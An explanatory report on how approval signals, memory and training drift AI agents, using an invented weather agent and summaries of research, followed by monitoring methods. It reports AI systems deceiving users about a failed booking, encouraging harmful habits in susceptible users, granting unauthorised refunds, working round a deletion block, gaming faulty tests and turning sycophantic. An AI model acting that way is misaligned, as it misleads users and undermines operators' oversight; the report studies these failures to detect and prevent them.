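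Over nine runs, the characters added 111 moral boundaries to their profiles. Of these, 27 were promises not to deceive themselves, such as "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy." A kindly teacher and a cult leader both added such promises, although the prompts never mentioned self-deception.

One explanation is that Haiku tends to write about self-deception whenever it is asked to reflect on itself, whichever character it is playing. The experiment can't confirm this because it had no control without personas. The setup may also have encouraged the characters to describe personal change, since it showed them two versions of themselves and asked whether they were still the same. Hazel's posts on Moltbook dwelt on similar themes, but the desert characters had no votes to influence them. Self-criticism in a SOUL.md file is therefore weak evidence of readers' influence.

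Revisions were also rare. A separate study varied how much important memory had to build up before a character reflected. At the lowest setting, 5 of 25 characters revised their profiles within 40 turns, compared with 2 at the middle setting and 1 at the highest. This software setting had a large influence on how fast profiles changed because it controlled how often characters reflected. An agent that reviews its notes at every heartbeat is therefore likely to make more edits than one that reviews them once a month, even with the same readers.

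Counting edits can exaggerate how much has changed. In one run, the ruthless characters had a net gain of nine boundaries, but after the researchers excluded close paraphrases and lines that concerned only the character itself, the net gain in boundaries protecting others was one. The simulation did not enforce any boundaries, and the study did not test whether characters behaved differently after adding one. Many characters also died of thirst before they could reflect, so the edits come disproportionately from those that survived longer.

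Even one reflection can change how a model describes itself. In *Do AI Personas Grow?*, the personas wrote a short reflection on each life event before they retook the personality test. Their scores changed more than in repeated tests without an event, and the difference remained after three unrelated exchanges. Scores changed about as often on traits that the event is not known to affect in people as on traits that it is known to affect. Prompting an agent at each heartbeat to reflect on what it has learned from a popular post could have a similar effect, and the resulting self-description might have little to do with what readers liked.

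### Repetition without readers

*AutoPersonas* (Mengchen Li, 2026) shows that an agent can write about the same few things every week even without an audience, so this repetition doesn't necessarily mean that it has found what its audience wants. Li, who works for Latrix, a company that builds AI personas, calls the problem self-locking, in which new events keep appearing in a persona's life but lead back to the same places, relationships and unmade decisions.

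In the main test, eight models each wrote 40 days in the life of the same persona, with five events a day, and earlier events and summaries fed into the later ones. In an average five-day period, between 95.2% and 97.6% of events, depending on the model, were of a type that had already occurred. These percentages are less striking than they look because the study sorted events into only 10 or 11 types, and once each type had appeared, every further event had to count as a repeat.

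A finer sorting by theme is more convincing. The models produced between 24 and 42 themes in 200 events, so 79 to 88% of events repeated an earlier theme. In the last ten days, 50 new events introduced only two to eight new themes. Making one model's word choices more random did not widen its range of actions. However, the experiment included no human diary for comparison, and most people's lives would also look repetitive if someone sorted 200 of their events by theme.

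Li attributes the repetition partly to the models, which tend to produce familiar continuations, and partly to the stored context, which makes new events resemble old ones. The figures do not separate the two causes. In another comparison, a standalone generator that Li describes as having no runtime feedback repeated themes in 88% of events. The company's full system, which fed summaries and reflections back into the persona's life, repeated them in 61.8%. The runs differed in length, but this result fits poorly with the idea that more stored context always means more repetition. A better test would include a version that wrote each day from the original persona alone, with no record of earlier days.

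Latrix also reports cutting the 61.8% to 39.4% with an undisclosed method. The comparison used one run with the method and one without, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Even so, if Tern has written about little but roof sensors for a month, an operator can't infer that votes caused it, because Tern's own notes about roof sensors may be enough.

### Letting an agent edit its own file

Suppose Tern has permission to edit its persona file, SOUL.md. A post about a record temperature gets many votes, and Tern saves a note that posts about records do well. A few days later, while reviewing its notes, it adds "Be first with every record" to SOUL.md. The operator notices and restores the old version, but the note remains, so Tern may keep rushing its posts and may add the same line again at the next review.

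A rollback therefore has to restore the notes as well as the persona file, ideally from copies made on the same date. This would lose some useful notes, so the operator could instead review everything Tern has saved since the first unwanted edit. Making SOUL.md read-only, as Wilson and colleagues did, prevents such edits. But it can't keep the agent's character fixed, since exchanging memories in the study by Alisch and colleagues changed behaviour about as much as a new persona did. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent suggest edits to its persona file for a person to accept or reject.

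None of these experiments tested whether audience feedback starts such a chain of events. *MoltNet* and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* used real votes, but the votes were not randomly assigned.

Researchers could fill this gap by running many copies of Tern on a real network and having software alter the vote counts before each copy reads them. One group would see high counts on its sensational posts, another would see them on its dry posts, and a third would see no counts. Half the copies in each group could edit their persona files. Every session would start a new conversation, so only files and notes would carry over. Each week, all the copies would do the same task, in which checking the second sensor delays a popular post. After a month, the researchers would restore the persona file in some copies, clear the notes in others, and do both in the rest.

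One agent per condition would not be enough. In the earlier numerical example with a pull back towards the persona, identical agents' final clickbait scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so two of them would differ by 5 points or more about one time in eight. Ten copies per group would make a 5-point effect easy to see, but a 1-point effect would take about 80 per group.

The simulated platforms of Alisch and colleagues would be an easier place to start, since they already have likes and comments and can run the same world repeatedly. All the readers would be language models, but so are most readers on Moltbook.

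## What happens when approval is the reward

Tern, the invented weather agent, can read its votes, but its instructions don't include getting more of them. In other systems, approval is the goal. An operator may tell an agent to make its posts more engaging, or a company may train a model on users' ratings so that it gives popular kinds of answer more often. Feedback changes such systems much more reliably than it changed the agents in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, whose later posts did not become more like the ones that had earned votes.

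### Asking for a more engaging tweet

A model with fixed weights can become more harmful within a single task if it is repeatedly told to increase one thing. Pan, Jones and colleagues (2024) called this in-context reward hacking. *LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the original finding that GPT-4's tweets became more toxic as it tried to make them more engaging, and repeats the experiment with four models.

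The agent writes a tweet on a given topic. The software then prompts the agent to rewrite it to get more engagement, and repeats this for several rounds. Google's Perspective API rates how rude or abusive each version is.

To see whether toxicity rose during a run, Wan and colleagues compared every pair of versions using Kendall's coefficient:

(C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of versions, C is the number of pairs in which the later version is more toxic, and D is the number in which it is less toxic. If five versions have toxicity scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.06, 0.11 and 0.15, the later version is more toxic in nine of the ten pairs and less toxic in one, so the coefficient is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. A run counted as rising if its coefficient was above zero.

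| Model | Runs with rising toxicity | The same, when the agent checked each tweet for harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 59% |
| GPT-4 | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 69% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 85% | 58% |

If toxicity had no trend, it would rise in about half the runs by chance, so the 55% for GPT-3.5 is a small effect. The percentages also don't measure how much toxicity rose, because a run that goes from 0.02 to 0.03 counts the same as one that ends in abuse.

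No real reader saw these tweets. GPT-3.5 judged how engaging they were, and the agent worked from its previous tweet and the request to improve it, so the experiment is better evidence about the effect of the request than about that of readers. A useful control would be to ask for the same number of revisions without mentioning engagement, since repeated rewriting might make a text more extreme by itself.

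In a version closer to a social network, four copies of a model wrote tweets at the same time, and the most engaging tweet became the starting point for all four in the next round. Toxicity rose in 69% of GPT-4's runs and 50% of GPT-3.5's. Both rates were slightly lower than when each model worked alone, so competition, at least among copies of one model, did not make toxicity more likely to rise.

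Checking each tweet for harm hardly helped GPT-4, perhaps because each version can be slightly nastier than the last without being bad enough to fail a yes-or-no test. Having the model list the risks of the task before it started worked better, lowering GPT-4's figure to 42%. Wan and colleagues' full method lowered it to 37%, but that method also favours drafts with low Perspective scores, the same scores used to measure success.

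Wan and colleagues also gave agents practical tasks with simulated tools, and a judge model found unsafe behaviour in 22% of GPT-4's runs and 33% of Llama's. One agent had to delete every to-do item with "Test" in the title. When it got an error message saying that an item was protected, it tried to change the item's status so it could delete it. This is closer to a failure of values than toxicity is, since toxicity is mostly a matter of tone, but the feedback was an error message unrelated to approval.

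GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, but *COBALT* (2026) finds that recent models do something similar in programming. When the tests that check their code contain mistakes, they often rewrite the code to pass the faulty tests.

### Memories chosen by their ratings

An agent that rereads its best-rated conversations can start to pursue approval without being told to. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes one such agent, whose memory linked refunds with high ratings. It began offering refunds to customers who had not asked for them. Particular past incidents could cause this change without a long build-up. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* tested the same design on 11 leading models in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and reports a sharp rise in such behaviour, including unauthorised refunds, once the memory was switched on.

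A refund costs the business money, so the change affects what the agent does and who benefits from it. The change also happened while the agent's weights were fixed.

### Training on simulated readers

Training can push a model further than a prompt can, because it changes the weights. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three settings: selling products, campaigning for election and posting about the news on social media.

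For the social media task, a model read a news article and wrote two posts about it. Twenty simulated readers, all played by GPT-4o mini with different invented biographies, wrote down their thoughts on both posts and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learned to produce the post that most readers had chosen. In text feedback, it also learned to predict the readers' thoughts. The instructions told the models to stay truthful throughout.

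El and Zou tested the trained models on 1,024 new articles. Posts by Qwen trained with text feedback beat those of the untrained Qwen 57.5% of the time, which the paper reports as a 7.5% gain in engagement. GPT-4o, acting as a fact checker, flagged disinformation in 4.79% of the trained model's posts (about 49), compared with 1.66% (about 17) before training, an increase of 189%.

In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model gave no figure, and the model trained with text feedback wrote that 80 people had died. The error is small but is the same kind of failure as Tern's unchecked temperature record.

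The 189% figure is the largest of eight results. El and Zou repeated all the experiments with a second audience, whose members they described only by age, sex, education, income and place of residence.

| Model and training | Win rate with biographies | Disinformation with biographies | Win rate with demographic details | Disinformation with demographic details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 55.4% | +139% | 52.4% | −12% |
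| Qwen, text feedback | 57.5% | +189% | 55.7% | +77% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 52.8% | −15% | 55.1% | −25% |
| Llama, text feedback | 52.4% | −29% | 55.8% | −3% |

The trained models won more often in all eight cases, but disinformation rose in only three. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The untrained Qwen model's disinformation rate was 1.66% in one set of runs and 2.70% in the other, so some of the differences are probably noise.

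Two other effects were more consistent. Populist language in election messages rose in all eight comparisons, by 6% to 25%. Misleading claims about products also rose in all eight, although several of these increases were small compared with the variation between runs. Pleasing an audience may well favour a more combative tone, but it does not seem to require false statements about the news.

### How far simulated readers stand for real ones

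El and Zou checked their simulated audience against people only for the sales task, not for social media posts. Participants compared product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama models and preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated customers had preferred them 55.9% of the time. This is good evidence that simulated customers can predict which description people will like.

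News is a harder case because the simulated readers saw two posts without the article, so they could not tell whether 78 or 80 people had died. Some real readers would know, and a correction in the replies could make a post less popular. El and Zou accept that real users might penalise invented facts. The simulated readers and the writers were also language models, whose choices may favour certain styles for reasons that don't apply to people.

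The second objection is weaker for an agent on Moltbook, because most of its readers are also language models. The larger difference is how much attention posts get. The twenty simulated readers compared every pair of posts and always chose one, whereas more than half of the posts on Moltbook received no votes.

Building simulated readers from records of real ones can make them more realistic. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a model trained on 636 million reactions by 2.5 million users of a Chinese-language platform. From a user's last 150 reactions, the model predicts whether that user will like, share, save or dislike the next item, and what comment the user might leave. These predictions can serve as the reward for training another model. This comes close to training on a social network's live reactions, but because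 the reactions are recorded, they would not show a reader getting tired of a new style after a month.

### Training on users' ratings

A chatbot can have more information about the person who will rate it than a posting agent usually has. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on ratings would lead a model to exploit that information. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and trained it further in repeated rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the training made answers like the popular ones more likely and those like the unpopular ones less likely.

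In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, and within a few rounds of training it was telling them the booking had succeeded. In another, users talked about a harmful habit they were tempted to resume, and the chatbot learned to encourage them because they rewarded it for doing so.

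The second result seems inevitable because the researchers had written users who rewarded bad advice, so Williams and colleagues made most of the users sensible and left only 2% who rewarded encouragement. The background descriptions of that 2% hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The trained model behaved well with the other 98% and harmfully with the 2%. It could do this even when the descriptions did not mention gullibility and the groups differed in some other way.

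An operator could easily miss such behaviour. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98 to the power of 50). The behaviour also did not show up on standard public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, where the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as before training.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

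When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. An operator who asked such a model why it gave the advice would probably be told that it was meant to help the user.

All the users were simulated, so the study can't show how common such ratings are among real people. Its argument holds even if only a small minority gives them, which is plausible. It applies less directly to public posts, because everybody reads the same text. A posting agent could still treat people differently in its replies and private messages, where it can look up what each person has written before.

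### Sycophancy in ordinary training data

Sycophancy means sacrificing accuracy or good judgment to tell people what they want to hear. Companies noticed it in chatbots well before any of them trained on users' heart or thumb ratings, and the usual explanation was how they collected human preferences. In that process, paid workers or volunteers compare two answers, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

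*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found sycophancy in all the assistants it tested, then looked for a cause in a dataset published by Anthropic in which people chose between pairs of answers. The study described each pair by 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Other things being equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer an answer that agreed with the user, but they also favored truthful answers.

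In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (October 2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta improved on this by separating agreement that a user deserves from agreement that is wrong, since a chatbot that confirms a correct claim is only being accurate. They graded answers in three collections of human preferences.

| Collection | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference |
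|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (paid workers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (volunteers on a public site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment (people in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Raters had a weak preference for agreement, much of it in cases where the user was right, but the preference varied greatly between groups of raters. When users made false or indefensible claims about moral or personal matters, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A company that trains on votes from a public site may therefore get a more flattering model than one that pays a broad panel of raters, even if both use the same training method.

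Many companies now replace some human raters with a language model that judges responses against written criteria such as empathy or supportiveness. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against criteria that stressed such values and against others that played them down. After 1,000 steps, training on the first kind produced about 3 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than training on the second. They had deliberately picked values likely to have this effect, and values chosen at random sometimes increased such agreement and sometimes reduced it. They cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training a model to sound warm also made it less accurate and more sycophantic.

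Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their largest effect without any training. They gave 14 models messages designed to elicit inappropriate agreement, with or without a description of the user immediately beforehand. The description raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when the conversation came from a different person, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly.

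Based on this evidence, an OpenClaw agent's USER.md file, or any notes it keeps on people who reply to it, could make the agent more agreeable towards the people described, from the first session on. The study used artificial users and deliberately difficult messages, so 7 points is probably too high an estimate for ordinary conversation.

### Hearts from real users

The best public measurement of training on real people's reactions also comes from Meta. Users of its chatbot can add a heart to a message, and they do so for about one in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only the weight given to predicted hearts relative to helpfulness and safety.

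Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to have one. The model learned to say goodbye, and with the highest weight it sometimes did so on every turn while the user was still talking. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their replies also became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

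Most of this is a change in tone, as Han and colleagues say, but the safety score also fell. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, so the reward model sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores. Rewarding approval can therefore change a model's values as well as its tone, and only the separate safety reward limited that effect here.

The 28% increase took hearts from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a difference of that size takes about 230,000 messages from each version. A company with a popular chatbot can collect that many, but Tern, at three posts a day, would need about 200 years. The comparison is a little unfair because votes on Moltbook are more common than hearts on Meta's chatbot, but a single agent's record is still a very poor source for learning about small differences in what people like.

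### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

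OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, came within days and attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It reported that the update combined several changes, involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI thought that together the changes had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

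The two accounts differ slightly on how new the thumbs ratings were. In the first, OpenAI says it already used them to teach its models, so the update may have increased their influence rather than introduced them. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports a test that removed one change at a time. The ratings probably contributed a good deal, as Meta's experiment also suggests, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

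OpenAI's checks understandably missed the model's sycophancy. Its automatic tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and general chat, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also gave the update to a small group of users, who liked it, so the company released it.

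That last test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, the same signal that the new reward was based on. A model that has learned to earn approval will score well on a test that counts approval, however it earned that approval. An operator who judges changes to an agent by the votes on its posts is likely to miss such problems for the same reason.

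In some ways the case was the easiest kind to repair, because OpenAI knew when the behaviour had started, had kept the earlier weights, and could replace the model for everyone in a day. But restoring the weights would not by itself remove anything the flattering version had saved to a user's memory during those days. OpenAI had seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

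The episode is also better documented than Tay's, since OpenAI identified the signal and explained how training used it. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Retraining an agent while people use it

GPT-4o changed in one large update. Some newer systems learn from users more or less continuously, so their weights change soon after users react.

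*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) is a system that trains personal agents using what happens after each action, such as the user's reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. It extracts a judgment of how well the action went and any hint about what the agent should have done. A separate program uses both to train the model while the agent keeps working. If a user has to repeat a question or correct an answer, that counts against the answer.

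Adding this system to an OpenClaw agent would remove the protection of fixed weights. The system can treat tool output as feedback, so if the agent fetched replies to its public posts, it might also be trained on strangers' reactions. *OpenClaw-RL* is designed around the agent's own user, and its results concern usefulness to that person, so the effect of a hostile or flattering crowd on such an agent is unknown.

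Cursor, a company that makes programming software, already retrains its coding agent Composer on live use. In a comparison with real users, a retrained version's edits survived in the user's code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Cursor also reports that reward hacking is especially serious in this kind of training, because the model can exploit any weakness in the software that collects the data. Code survival is a better reward than a heart on a post, since people tend to delete code that doesn't work. Posts have no equally good test of quality unless readers check their claims.

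### What an ordinary posting agent lacks

| System | What makes it pursue approval | What feedback it gets | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent on Moltbook | Nothing, in the standard routine | A few votes or none | No movement towards popular posts in one study |
| Tweet-rewriting loop | An instruction in every round | Its own last tweet | Tone, in 55 to 85% of runs |
| Memory sorted by ratings | The rule for what to store | Ratings of past conversations | Conduct, such as unauthorised refunds |
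| El and Zou's models | Training | 20 simulated readers for each pair of posts | Popularity in every case, accuracy in some |
| Meta's chatbot | Training | Hearts on real messages | Mainly tone |

The first row leaves out *MoltNet*, which reported movement away from agents' profiles rather than towards popular posts.

The comparisons are also much cleaner in training. El and Zou's readers chose between two posts about the same article, and Meta's training picked the best of four answers to the same prompt, so any difference in approval came from the writing. Tern's posts go out on different days, about different weather, to whoever is online. If a dry post about frost gets no votes and an excited one about a heatwave gets ten, the difference may be due to the weather rather than the tone.

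Training also works whether or not the model attends to its score, because the software selects the popular answers and adjusts the weights toward them. Votes would change Tern's behavior only if it opened its notifications, compared the votes, drew a conclusion and acted on it later.

A small edit can supply several of the missing pieces. Suppose Tern's operator adds a line to its routine: "Look up your five most popular posts and write something that will do better." Tern now has a goal, a ranked list and its own earlier text to build on, so it is much closer to the tweet-rewriting loop than to the average agent on Moltbook. In the experiments, such requests changed tone first, but the refunds and the invented death toll suggest that Tern could also lose its habit of checking the second sensor, even though the operator might regard the line as a tip about style.

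## How to detect slow change in a running agent

If Tern's operator adds a line about popular posts to Tern's routine, the operator can learn its effect only by measuring Tern before and after. Unintended changes are harder to detect because they have no known start date. To detect them, the operator needs a record of what the agent was like at the start, measurements that don't change the agent, and similar agents to compare it with.

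### A fixed starting point

Before the first public post, the operator saves a dated copy of the persona file, operating rules, memory and scheduled routine, along with the exact model version and software settings. The operator also saves the instructions the agent downloads from Moltbook, since posting on the site fell by almost half after Moltbook rewrote them.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) adds a versioned "identity contract", which the operator keeps separate from the agent's own files. It lists the agent's name, origins, mission, values in order of priority, usual ways of working, and who may change any of these. Tern's contract might put accuracy before speed and let only the operator change the rule about the second sensor. Tern could still rewrite SOUL.md, but the contract used to judge the edit would stay the same.

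The operator also needs to measure a baseline, because an agent gives different answers to the same question on the same day. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) recommends measuring this variation before testing any remedy. The operator can score Tern daily for a month, with its usual files and feed in its context, and record the mean and standard deviation of each measure.

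### Every version of the files

A version-control system such as git can save the agent's folder after every session and show which lines changed. The schedule for saving should not depend on the agent. *MicroVerse* recorded its characters' profiles at fixed intervals as well as after revisions, so the timing of its records did not depend only on when a character chose to change.

To compare two versions, *MicroVerse* treated a removed line and an added line as one revised rule if they shared at least 80% of their distinct words and scored at least 0.85 on a measure of matching word order. By this test, "Check every reading twice" and "Check each reading twice" are separate rules, because they share only three of five distinct words. But "Never publish a record temperature before checking it against the second sensor" still counts as the same rule if "Never" becomes "Always". A person therefore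 has to read the changed lines that the software finds.

The operator should also save the text behind any link in the files, because that text can change while the link stays the same, as Ash's instructions did in *Agents of Chaos*. The operator should check the files as often as the fastest-changing important part of the agent changes. Tallam argues that the deepest layer still changing should determine how often to check, so an agent that writes notes every day needs frequent checks even if nobody has edited SOUL.md for months.

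### Probes on a copy

If an agent answers a test question in its normal conversation, the question stays in its context and the agent may write a note about it. The copying method in *ContextEcho* avoids this. For an OpenClaw agent, the operator copies the agent's folder and current conversation to another machine, then removes the Moltbook key and other passwords from the copy so it can't post. The operator runs one probe on the copy, saves the answer and the tool log, and deletes the copy. The next probe starts from a new copy.

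An operator who tests only what an agent knows about itself can miss a change in how it presents itself. Zhao and Zhao gave 16 invented identities to three versions of GPT-5.6. All 48 agents named the identity that came before them when asked directly, but only one mentioned it when asked to describe in four sentences who they were and where they came from. The second question was vaguer, and agents gave many more details in a follow-up test when the cues were clearer. An operator therefore needs to keep the wording of each probe fixed, or they may mistake the effect of new wording for a change in persona.

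An agent's questionnaire answers often don't match its behavior, so at least one probe should be a task. Tern's copy could receive a record reading from the roof while the second sensor takes ten minutes to respond. The tool log would show whether the copy waited. If Tern normally waits in 95% of runs, four or more failures in a batch of 20 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. If the rate had fallen to 80%, a batch would have four or more failures about 59% of the time, so two or three weekly batches would probably reveal the change.

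The task must also depend on the persona. Zhao and Zhao pair identities that should give opposite answers to the same question. To check this, Tern's operator could run the task once with a persona file that puts speed first. If that version also waits for the second sensor, the probe is measuring the underlying model's habits, and its results would stay the same even if Tern's persona disappeared.

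For written answers, Luo and Laban measure how far the embedding of each new answer is from the embedding of the answer recorded before any interaction began. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) instead reduces a set of answers to a short code, called a hash, and counts how many symbols differ from the original hash. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so this would work only with multiple-choice answers or a hash designed to give similar texts similar codes.

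### Real posts and outside changes

Probes cover only the situations the operator thought of, so the operator should also score the agent's real posts. Some useful measures need no judge. *ContextEcho* counted hedging phrases, expressive phrases, dashes and paragraph breaks, measured length, and noted whether an answer named a definite favourite, all of which describe tone. To measure conduct, Tern's operator can match every published temperature to the tool log and calculate the share that Tern checked against the second sensor.

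The operator also needs to log everything else that could have changed the posts, including model upgrades, new settings, edits by people, requests for particular posts and changes to the site. Requests must be logged when people make them, because the timing of posts is a poor guide to who initiated them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends recording an approval for each change to prompts or configuration. It also recommends keeping "fingerprints" of models that run on another company's servers, because the company may update them. A simple fingerprint would be the model's answers to a few fixed prompts, without any of Tern's files.

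### Copies that never see the votes

To isolate the effect of feedback, the operator can run a reference copy of Tern from the same starting files. The copy uses the same model and schedule and reads the same 25 posts at each heartbeat, but it receives no replies, votes or follower counts. Its own posts go to a private folder. It can still write notes, so it may change through its own work and what it reads.

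Another copy of the agent can start from the original files every day. It reads that day's feed but keeps no memory of earlier days, so it can help show whether a change in behavior came from the model, the software or the news.

| Comparison | What a lasting difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The daily fresh copy now and in the first month | A change in the model, software, feed or scoring |
| The copy without feedback and the daily fresh copy | An effect of accumulated notes, files and conversation |
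| Tern and the copy without feedback | An effect of replies, votes and follower counts |

The last comparison is good evidence only with several copies, because two identical agents can drift apart by chance. The copies are also not fully isolated from Tern, since other agents may discuss its posts in the feed that every copy reads. Tern also writes more than a copy that gets no replies, so the operator could give some copies neutral replies, such as factual questions about the weather, to see whether conversation alone has the same effect as praise. Each copy costs about as much to run as another agent, so a hobbyist might run them only one week in four.

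### Why a moving baseline hides slow change

Comparing today's score with the average of the previous seven days works for a sudden change but not for a slow one. Suppose Tern's clickbait score rises by 0.02 standard deviations a day. The previous seven days are on average four days back, so today's score will be only 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 standard deviations above their average. After 100 days the difference is still 0.08, although the score has risen by 2 standard deviations since the start.

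Nobody would notice a difference of 0.08, because the difference between one day and the average of seven others has a standard deviation of about 1.07 by chance alone. A 30-day average is little better, since it raises the expected difference only to 0.31. Slow change therefore has to be measured against the fixed starting point.

### Adding up small differences

Even against a fixed starting point, a small shift is hard to see on any single day. A cumulative-sum chart collects the evidence over many days. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) traces the method to a 1954 paper by Page. One version is:

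S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.25)

Here z(t) is the day's score minus the starting mean, divided by the starting standard deviation. S begins at 0, and the operator investigates when S passes 8.

If Tern's score started with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4, scores of 22, 25, 19, 24 and 26 over five days would give z values of 0.5, 1.25, −0.25, 1 and 1.5. S would then be 0.25, 1.25, 0.75, 1.5 and 2.75. None of these days is unusual on its own, but S rises overall.

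The 0.25 is half the shift the chart is meant to catch, which is the usual choice according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. If nothing has changed, S loses 0.25 a day on average and keeps returning to zero. After a lasting rise of half a standard deviation, it gains 0.25 a day instead.

The table compares this chart with a simpler rule that raises an alarm when a single day's value is more than three standard deviations above the starting mean. The figures for the chart come from tables by the software company SAS, and those for the simpler rule follow from the normal distribution.

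| Lasting rise, in standard deviations | Average days to an alarm, cumulative sum | Average days to an alarm, single-day limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 737 | 741 |
| 0.25 | 84 | 336 |
| 0.5 | 29 | 161 |
| 1 | 11 | 44 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 2 |

With the same rate of false alarms, about one in 740 days, the chart detects a shift of half a standard deviation in 29 days, while the single-day limit takes 161. The single-day limit is faster for very large shifts, so it makes sense to use both. The chart detects only rises. A mirrored version would detect falls, such as a decline in the share of readings that Tern checks, but running both versions on one measure would double the false alarms.

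### When those figures don't hold

The figures assume that the daily scores are independent and normally distributed, that the shift is sudden, and that the operator knows the true starting mean and standard deviation. With a real agent, probably none of these assumptions will hold exactly.

Slow drift takes longer to detect than a sudden shift. If the score rose by 0.02 standard deviations a day, the chart would need roughly five or six weeks to detect the change, and by then the score would have risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation. The single-day limit would need about two months. *Statistical Process Control* (Knoth, 2024), a free software package, includes calculations for both gradual drift and sudden shifts.

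An error in the starting mean can make false alarms much more frequent. With 30 independent days of data, about one operator in 12 will estimate a mean that is too low by at least a quarter of a standard deviation. This has the same effect on the chart as a small permanent rise, so false alarms come every 84 days or sooner instead of every 737. A longer starting period makes such errors less likely, as long as the agent isn't already drifting during it.

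Dependence between days is a worse problem. If Tern rereads its old posts, a high score on Monday makes a high score on Tuesday more likely, and a run of such days will look like a shift on the chart. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports an extreme case in agents that predict their surroundings with an internal model. The background level of their prediction errors varied, and a cumulative-sum chart raised false alarms more than 95% of the time. Those were not language-model agents, but a feed that changes with the news could cause similar false alarms. The operator can run the chart on reference copies first and raise the alarm threshold until false alarms are rare.

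Charting the difference between Tern's scores and those of a reference copy removes the effect of news that influences both, but adds the copy's own random variation. If the two sets of scores vary independently, the average time to detect a shift of half a standard deviation rises from 29 days to about 49. Comparing Tern with the average of four copies reduces it to about 34 days.

### Reading traits inside the model

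All these measures use what an agent writes or does. Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues described in 2025, instead measure traits in the model's activations. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes them as directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, a tendency to invent facts, or harmful intent. A reply's position along a direction indicates how strongly the model expresses the trait, much as the Assistant Axis indicates distance from the default persona.

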